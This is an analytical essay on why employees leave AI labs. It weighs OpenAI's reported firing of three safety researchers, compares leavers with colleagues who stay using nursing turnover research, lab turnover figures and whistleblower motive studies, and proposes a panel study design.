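CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying of the researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not describe them.

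Publishing details could reveal the secrets an employer wants to protect, invade the researchers' privacy or hurt the employer's position in a lawsuit. OpenAI's vagueness is therefore only weak evidence that it had nothing specific to report.

#### The researchers' account

The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They denied leaking information to the press about a design that would make models harder to monitor, and wrote that the leak had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

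They also defended each of them separately. They said Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies on outside contacts while it was still writing them for an unprecedented investigation. They said Balesni was working on commitments between companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and that he had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

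Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was the email access. Balesni wrote that he thought the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

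The researchers' version is much more detailed, and OpenAI could contradict several parts of it if they were false, so the researchers are unlikely to have invented it outright. But the detail is about what they did, and they can only infer why OpenAI reacted as it did. They might also have left out whatever looked worst, as people defending themselves often do.

Their letter credits Wang with coining the term "pacing", which became popular through a petition to slow AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. This counts against the simplest account of retaliation, because the company plainly did not dismiss everyone who wanted a slowdown. If it punished these three for their views, something else about them must also have mattered, such as their contacts outside the company.

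#### Later developments

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked him to promise not to dismiss employees for sharing safety information, and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 groups of questions. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

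By then, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones during the investigation and found that they used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

Disappearing messages look suspicious because someone leaking secrets would want them. But someone who feared punishment for a conversation that broke no rules would want them too, and many people simply leave the setting on. Sutskever sent his memo in a disappearing email to directors who had asked for it. The deleted messages would have been the best evidence of what the three researchers told Greenblatt, so if the researchers were telling the truth, they also lost a chance to prove their innocence.

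In their letter, the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If either employee was among the three dismissed in October, the case that OpenAI retaliated would be considerably stronger.

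#### Records that could decide it

| Record | What would support OpenAI | What would support the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules on outside contacts, with dates | A clear rule already banned what they did | OpenAI wrote or tightened the rule afterwards |
| METR's copies of Korbak's messages | Secrets that the investigation did not need | Only material that the investigation needed |
| Material Balesni sent outside, and his managers' replies | Sensitive details remained, or he hid the contacts | Managers knew what he was sharing and agreed |
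| Email logs and IT requests | Wang opened many of the executive's messages | One opened message, a prompt report and an earlier request to end her access |
| The opening of the investigation file | A suspected leak started the inquiry | A complaint about their safety work started it |
| Records of similar breaches by other staff | Dismissals in other departments too | Others did the same and kept their jobs |

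METR's copies would be especially useful because OpenAI doesn't control them. OpenAI and the researchers could each choose what to release from their own files.

Even a proven breach would not establish the employer's motive, because an employer can use a real violation as a pretext. The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). A school board had refused to rehire a teacher who had made obscene gestures at students and had also told a radio station about a school memo. The Constitution protected the call to the station. The court held that the board could defend its decision by showing that it would have done the same without the call. The case concerned a public employer, and different laws cover OpenAI, but the court in effect applied the deciding-motive test to an employer.

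The best evidence on that question is how OpenAI treated other staff. Suppose the files showed that 40 employees had committed similar breaches, that 10 of them had criticised OpenAI's safety work, and that the company had dismissed three of the 40, all critics. If it had chosen the three at random, the chance of getting only critics would be about 1.2%. OpenAI could answer that the critics' breaches were more serious, because people who worry about safety talk more to outside safety groups. Someone would then have to read the messages to check whether that was true.

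A letter from 20 lawmakers can't force OpenAI to hand over any of this. A congressional committee with subpoena power or a judge in a lawsuit could require the company to produce the files, but neither could recover a Signal message that has disappeared from every phone.

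## Leavers compared with colleagues who stay

Even a complete file on one resignation would contain nothing about the colleagues who saw the same test results, worked for the same managers and stayed.

To learn why nurses resign from a hospital, managers need to compare leavers with stayers, meaning colleagues in comparable jobs who do not leave. Even if every nurse who resigns complains about night shifts, the complaint can't explain why only some nurses leave if those who stay hate night shifts just as much.

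### A study of nurses who resigned and nurses who remained

*Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* (1981) compared two ways of finding out why hospital nurses resigned, using the same group of nurses over one year. One was the exit interview, in which resigning nurses gave their main reasons in their own words. The other was a panel study, in which researchers followed the nurses over time and compared those who resigned with those who stayed to see what predicted resignation.

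They concluded that inferring causes from exit interviews alone was "overly simplistic and misleading". The interviews didn't include nurses who stayed, or baseline data on what the leavers had thought before they decided to go. The panel was more informative, but its implications for managers were more complicated.

Comparing leavers with colleagues who stay matters because deciding to leave can change how people see a job. A researcher who has accepted a rival's offer may start to notice faults she had put up with for years, and list them in her last week. She may also take the next worrying test result as proof that she was right to go.

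The causes of a resignation can also begin long before it. *Determinants of hospital staff nurse turnover* (1981) followed 1,259 nurses at two university-affiliated hospitals. Its results were consistent with a chain in which the autonomy nurses felt they had affected their job satisfaction, which affected their intention to leave, which in turn affected whether they resigned. Family status had no significant effect. If AI labs are similar, a researcher who lost control of her projects in January might resign in September and cite something that happened in August.

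### When the stayers are worried too

Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers loses 100 of them in a year, and 60 of those 100 fear an AI catastrophe. Whether this is good evidence that fear is driving people out depends on how many of the 900 who stayed share that fear.

| Stayers who fear a catastrophe | Worried researchers who leave | Other researchers who leave |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 6% |
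| 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 8% | 18% |

If 30% of stayers share the fear, worried researchers are three times as likely to leave as the rest. If 60% do, worry makes no difference to whether researchers leave, and if 80% do, worried researchers are more likely to stay than the rest. Someone who read only the leavers' statements could not tell these cases apart.

The last case is plausible. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, replied to Jacob Coxon's resignation post in a thread, writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He gave no figures. If he is right and senior staff also leave less often, worry would be correlated with staying. That would not mean that worry makes people stay, since senior staff also tend to have more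 shares and more say in what the company does.

Marks and Evan Hubinger both endorsed much of Coxon's warning. According to Nolan, Hubinger added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find a way to align superintelligence. All three men worked at Anthropic and held similar views of the danger, but only Coxon resigned. Marks's case, like Hubinger's, therefore shows that believing in the risk is not enough to make someone leave.

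The belief could still have been Coxon's deciding motive, since he might have stayed if he had thought AI was safe. But something else must have differed between him and the other two.

Their work may explain the difference. Coxon helped make models more capable, while Hubinger and Marks do safety research. Two people can agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10% and still act in opposite ways, because one thinks his work raises that chance and the other thinks his work lowers it. They may also have differed in savings, shares about to vest or how much they liked their teams, but outsiders know very little about these things.

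### The July 2026 letter

Worry extended beyond a few outspoken people. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

The number of signatories differs between sources because people kept signing. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on launch day, contains 1,134 names. The letter's page showed 1,171 a day later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported more than 1,200 on 30 July, and by 2 August the software blogger Simon Willison was quoting 1,324.

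The launch-day copy lists 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic reportedly had about 5,300 employees later that year, which suggests that roughly one in ten had signed on the first day. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks are all on the list, and Coxon resigned six weeks later.

However, a signature is a poor measure of a person's beliefs about AI risk. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Many employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their own bosses in public, which is easy to do. The letter also doesn't criticize any employer's handling of the danger. It describes every company as under pressure not to slow down alone, so a person could sign it while thinking that her own lab was doing as well as anyone could.

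Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, perhaps because they worried about their managers or about strangers online.

### Why worried people stay

People who stay often argue that they do more good inside. They say that one resignation will not stop a lab from building powerful AI, and that the lab will probably replace a worried researcher with someone less worried. Someone who stays can study the newest models and object to a release before it happens. If every worried person left, the labs would carry on with fewer people likely to object.

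Marks gave a less flattering explanation, writing that developers continue because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible competitors. Coxon had described Anthropic's staff similarly. According to Stanciuc, Coxon objected to private companies making such a decision alone. He and the colleagues who stayed seem to disagree more about what one person should do about the danger than about the danger itself.

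Some people who worry about AI risk even join a lab. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety, for Anthropic. His post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* discusses safety-focused people at AI companies. He noted that he was speaking only for himself but had shared the post with Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. People who join a lab, like those who leave, may have an employer among the readers of their public explanations.

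The argument for staying is also convenient for anyone with valuable unvested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point about whole companies in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He said that what people at a company consider reasonable depends on what the majority thinks and on their incentives, so he found it unsurprising that labs conclude that humanity will benefit if they win the race.

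An argument for staying can be convenient and still be right, so stayers deserve the same test as leavers. For a safety researcher, that means asking whether she would stay for an ordinary salary and whether she would leave if her team lost its computing power. Someone who can say in advance what would make her leave has a more credible case than someone who finds a new reason to stay after every disappointment. A capabilities researcher has a harder case to make, because she has to believe that her influence on the lab outweighs how much she speeds up its work.

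The same person can have sincere reasons for staying at a lab and, later, for leaving it. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference during his two years at OpenAI, and that he regretted not leaving sooner.

### What turnover figures can show

Kokotajlo counted about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI, of whom only about 16 remained by August 2024. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "sort of individually giving up". He said he could not speak to everyone's reasons.

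Losing nearly half of a group within months is striking, but Kokotajlo's count did not cover how many of OpenAI's capabilities researchers left over the same period. If half of them had also left, the exits would suggest general trouble at the company or generous offers from rivals. The departures were also probably not independent. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, left in May, and people often follow a boss they like or leave when a company breaks up their team.

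Three of the OpenAI leavers whom Goldman named, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills and Todor Markov, signed the July 2026 letter as Anthropic employees, and so did Leike. A fourth, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Unless they later changed their minds, these people did not leave OpenAI because they thought nobody should build advanced AI.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm's report on technology workers, provides newer, company-wide figures on how many recent hires each lab had kept. Fortune (2025) gave the results for people hired over the previous two years: 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. OpenAI had therefore lost a third of its recent hires, compared with almost half of its AGI safety staff in a shorter time. This suggests the safety staff left unusually fast, but the comparison is rough because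 the periods and kinds of employee differ. The retention figures also don't separate people who resigned from people who lost their jobs.

The Zeki Data figures that Nolan reported are closer to what an observer needs, because they cover only research and advanced engineering staff. Zeki used public information on 20,900 of these staff at 10 companies and may have missed some. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 of them for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At DeepMind, the ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

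These ratios do not measure how likely people are to leave, since a company can raise its ratio just by hiring faster. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. If a company hires r people for each one who leaves, and its staff grows by a fraction g in a year, then the leavers, as a share of the staff it had at the start, come to

g / (r − 1)

Zeki estimated average yearly growth since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. Dividing these rates by the hiring ratios, 21 for Anthropic and 4.7 for OpenAI, gives yearly departure rates of about 7% and 21%. These are rough estimates because the growth rates and hiring ratios cover different periods, but OpenAI seems to have lost researchers and engineers at about three times Anthropic's rate.

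Anthropic had the lowest turnover, even though it supplied nearly half of the letter's first signatures and Coxon thought its staff understood the danger better than OpenAI's. If fear of AI were enough to make people leave, Anthropic's turnover would probably have been higher. But its employees were also waiting for a stock market listing, and many of them presumably joined because they thought it was the most careful lab. Neither SignalFire nor Zeki measured what anyone believed, so their figures can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

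Data by role are even scarcer. Zeki found that 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind over the previous 12 months specialised in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Determining whether these specialists are more likely to leave than their colleagues would require their share among the people who stayed. Nolan reported no separate figure for safety researchers.

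### Studies of whistleblowers' motives

Researchers have not yet classified the motives of a large group of AI lab leavers. The nearest substitute is research on whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing, usually by their own employer. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries.

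The researchers filled in 58 fields for each case, usually after 90 to 180 minutes of research, and left a field blank when the evidence was thin. They preferred interviews and established news outlets as sources. Because whistleblowers have reason to exaggerate their altruism, the researchers also considered other people's accounts and what each person stood to gain.

| Motive | Present | Absent | Unclear |
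|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 26 (87%) | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 (33%) | 11 | 9 |
| Financial | 8 (27%) | 22 | 0 |
| Social standing | 1 (3%) | 19 | 10 |

Most of the 30 whistleblowers apparently had more than one motive. Only 7% were clearly moved by morality alone, though the true share could be as high as 37% because the record has gaps. Money may have been the sole motive for just one, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud. But only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample is weak evidence of how people behave when a large reward is available.

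The coding records whether a motive was present, which is easier to establish than whether it was decisive. A person with a moral objection and a grudge counts in both rows, even if she would have kept quiet without the grudge.

*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) is based on interviews with whistleblowers who could receive large rewards. All of them had taken part in successful lawsuits under the US False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Of the 42 whistleblowers identified in 17 cases settled between 2001 and 2009, 26 agreed to talk. After taxes and legal fees, their payments ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million.

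All 26 said the money had not motivated them. Eleven spoke of integrity, seven of altruism or public safety, seven of justice and five of protecting themselves from blame, and some gave more than one reason. A unanimous answer is a little hard to believe, and Kesselheim and colleagues warned that people may have given the socially desirable answer. But some evidence supports what they said. Only six had set out to bring this kind of lawsuit, while the others came to it after consulting a lawyer about something else or at the urging of family and friends. Of the 22 who had worked for the companies they accused, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally.

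A change of job may help explain why some people act while their colleagues do not. It was the trigger for 16 of those 22 employees, of whom ten had just joined the company and six had just been promoted. Newcomers may notice practices that everyone else has grown used to, and have fewer friends to lose by objecting. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only a few months when he resigned. But drug companies hire a lot of people, so many of the silent colleagues may have been new too, and the researchers did not report how many were.

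### Why famous cases look so principled

Both studies probably overstate how often people act for the public good. The 30 cases came from lists of notable whistleblowers, which are more likely to include people with admirable stories.

Studying only famous leavers can greatly overstate how many people left out of concern for the public. Suppose 1,000 people leave AI labs, and that concern for the public was a deciding motive for 200 of them. If 5% of those 200 become famous, compared with 0.5% of the other 800, ten of the 14 famous leavers will have had that motive. Someone who studied only the famous cases would find it in 71% of them, when the true figure for all leavers was 20%. Identifying each person's motives accurately would not correct this error, because it comes from who is in the sample.

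Beri and Baker acknowledged that their sample was small, favoured famous cases and included only successful reports. They argued that their finding on moral motives was still credible because Kesselheim and colleagues had found something similar among less famous people. This is only modest support, because the pharmaceutical whistleblowers in that study had also succeeded and were describing their own motives.

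Neither study could properly compare whistleblowers with the colleagues who kept quiet. Beri and Baker collected some information on those colleagues and used it to judge motives, but found it too sparse and imprecise to publish.

The comparison with AI labs also has limits. At least 77% of the insiders in the 30 cases reported while still employed, so blowing the whistle and resigning are different decisions. Whistleblowers report particular acts, such as fraud, whereas Coxon said he had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic.

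### A study that could separate the motives

A better study would apply the nurses' panel design to AI labs. University researchers would recruit safety and capabilities staff from several companies and survey them privately every three months, starting long before most of them thought of leaving. The surveys would ask how likely they thought a catastrophe was, how well they thought their employer was handling the danger and whether they thought staying did any good. They would also ask about managers, rank, access to computing power and outside offers.

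Researchers should measure beliefs about AI risk on a scale rather than classify people as worried or not. Campion, whose study of university leavers recommended continuous measures, noted that splitting a scale at its average loses as much statistical power as discarding 38% of the sample.

With permission, the researchers would link the answers to company records of vesting dates, share sales and team changes, and then to each leaver's later jobs. For any month, they could compare people who left with people in similar jobs who did not. A standard way to do this treats the chance of leaving as a product:

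chance of leaving this month = usual chance × effect of worry × effect of an offer × effect of shares about to vest

If the effect of worry were 2, a worried researcher would be twice as likely to leave as an unworried colleague with the same offers and vesting dates.

Such data could also reveal people like Ines, who would not have left without both her safety concerns and her friend's start-up. Suppose 1% of researchers with neither safety concerns nor an offer leave in a month. The rate is also 1% for those with only concerns, and 2% for those with only an offer. If the two worked separately, about 2% of people with both should leave. If 8% do, most of them would not have left with only one of the two.

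Vesting dates could also help, because a researcher's cliff depends on when she started, not on when a safety incident happens. Some people will therefore be two weeks short of their cliff when an incident happens, and others two weeks past it. If worried people in both groups resigned at the same rate, the shares were not holding them back, but if hardly anyone resigned before the cliff, money was at least delaying them.

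The study would have to be large. Suppose that 400 of 2,000 researchers are worried, and that 15% of them leave in a year, compared with 10% of the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap that big less than 1% of the time. In a group of 30, like OpenAI's AGI safety staff in early 2024, the same proportions would mean about one worried leaver and two or three others, too few to support a conclusion.

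Even a large study could mislead. The people who trust their employer least might refuse to take part, and others might answer less candidly if they thought a court could obtain their answers, as happened with Greg Brockman's journal. Worried researchers may also differ from their colleagues in ways that no survey measures. Labs have little reason to cooperate, because the results could embarrass them.

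An outsider could run a cruder version without permission. The July 2026 list names 867 people who signed while still employed. The researcher could match them with colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign, then follow both groups through public employment records to see who leaves. Signing is weak evidence of belief, so a small difference in departures would mean little, but the researcher would at least have chosen the groups before knowing who left.

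### What each motive predicts

A panel study would be most useful around a few kinds of event, because the motives predict different patterns.

| Deciding motive | Around a vesting cliff | After a share sale | After a safety dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk belief | Some worried people leave before it and lose the shares | Exits rise mostly among people who were already worried | Exits rise among worried people, even on teams that lost nothing |
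| Pay and liquidity | Very few exits just before it, and many just after | Exits rise whatever people believe | Little change unless the dispute threatens the share price |
| Status or influence | Little pattern of its own | Little pattern of its own | Exits rise among people who lost rank, staff or computing power |
| Founder conflict or ambition | Little effect on leaders whose shares vested long ago | Exits rise if the money helps people start companies | Several senior people leave together and a new company soon follows |

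Nearly everyone likes money, so departures would probably dip before a vesting cliff and rise after it whatever people's main motives were. The useful evidence comes from people who don't follow that pattern. Safety disputes are also hard to interpret, because the people most worried about AI are often on the team that loses the argument, so they lose status just as their fears grow.

Researchers on other teams who were worried about AI risk would be more informative. If some of them resigned after the dispute even though they had lost no staff or computing power, had shares due within weeks and had no job to go to, their exits would be hard to explain without their beliefs about that risk. A study of 2,000 people might include only a handful of such people.
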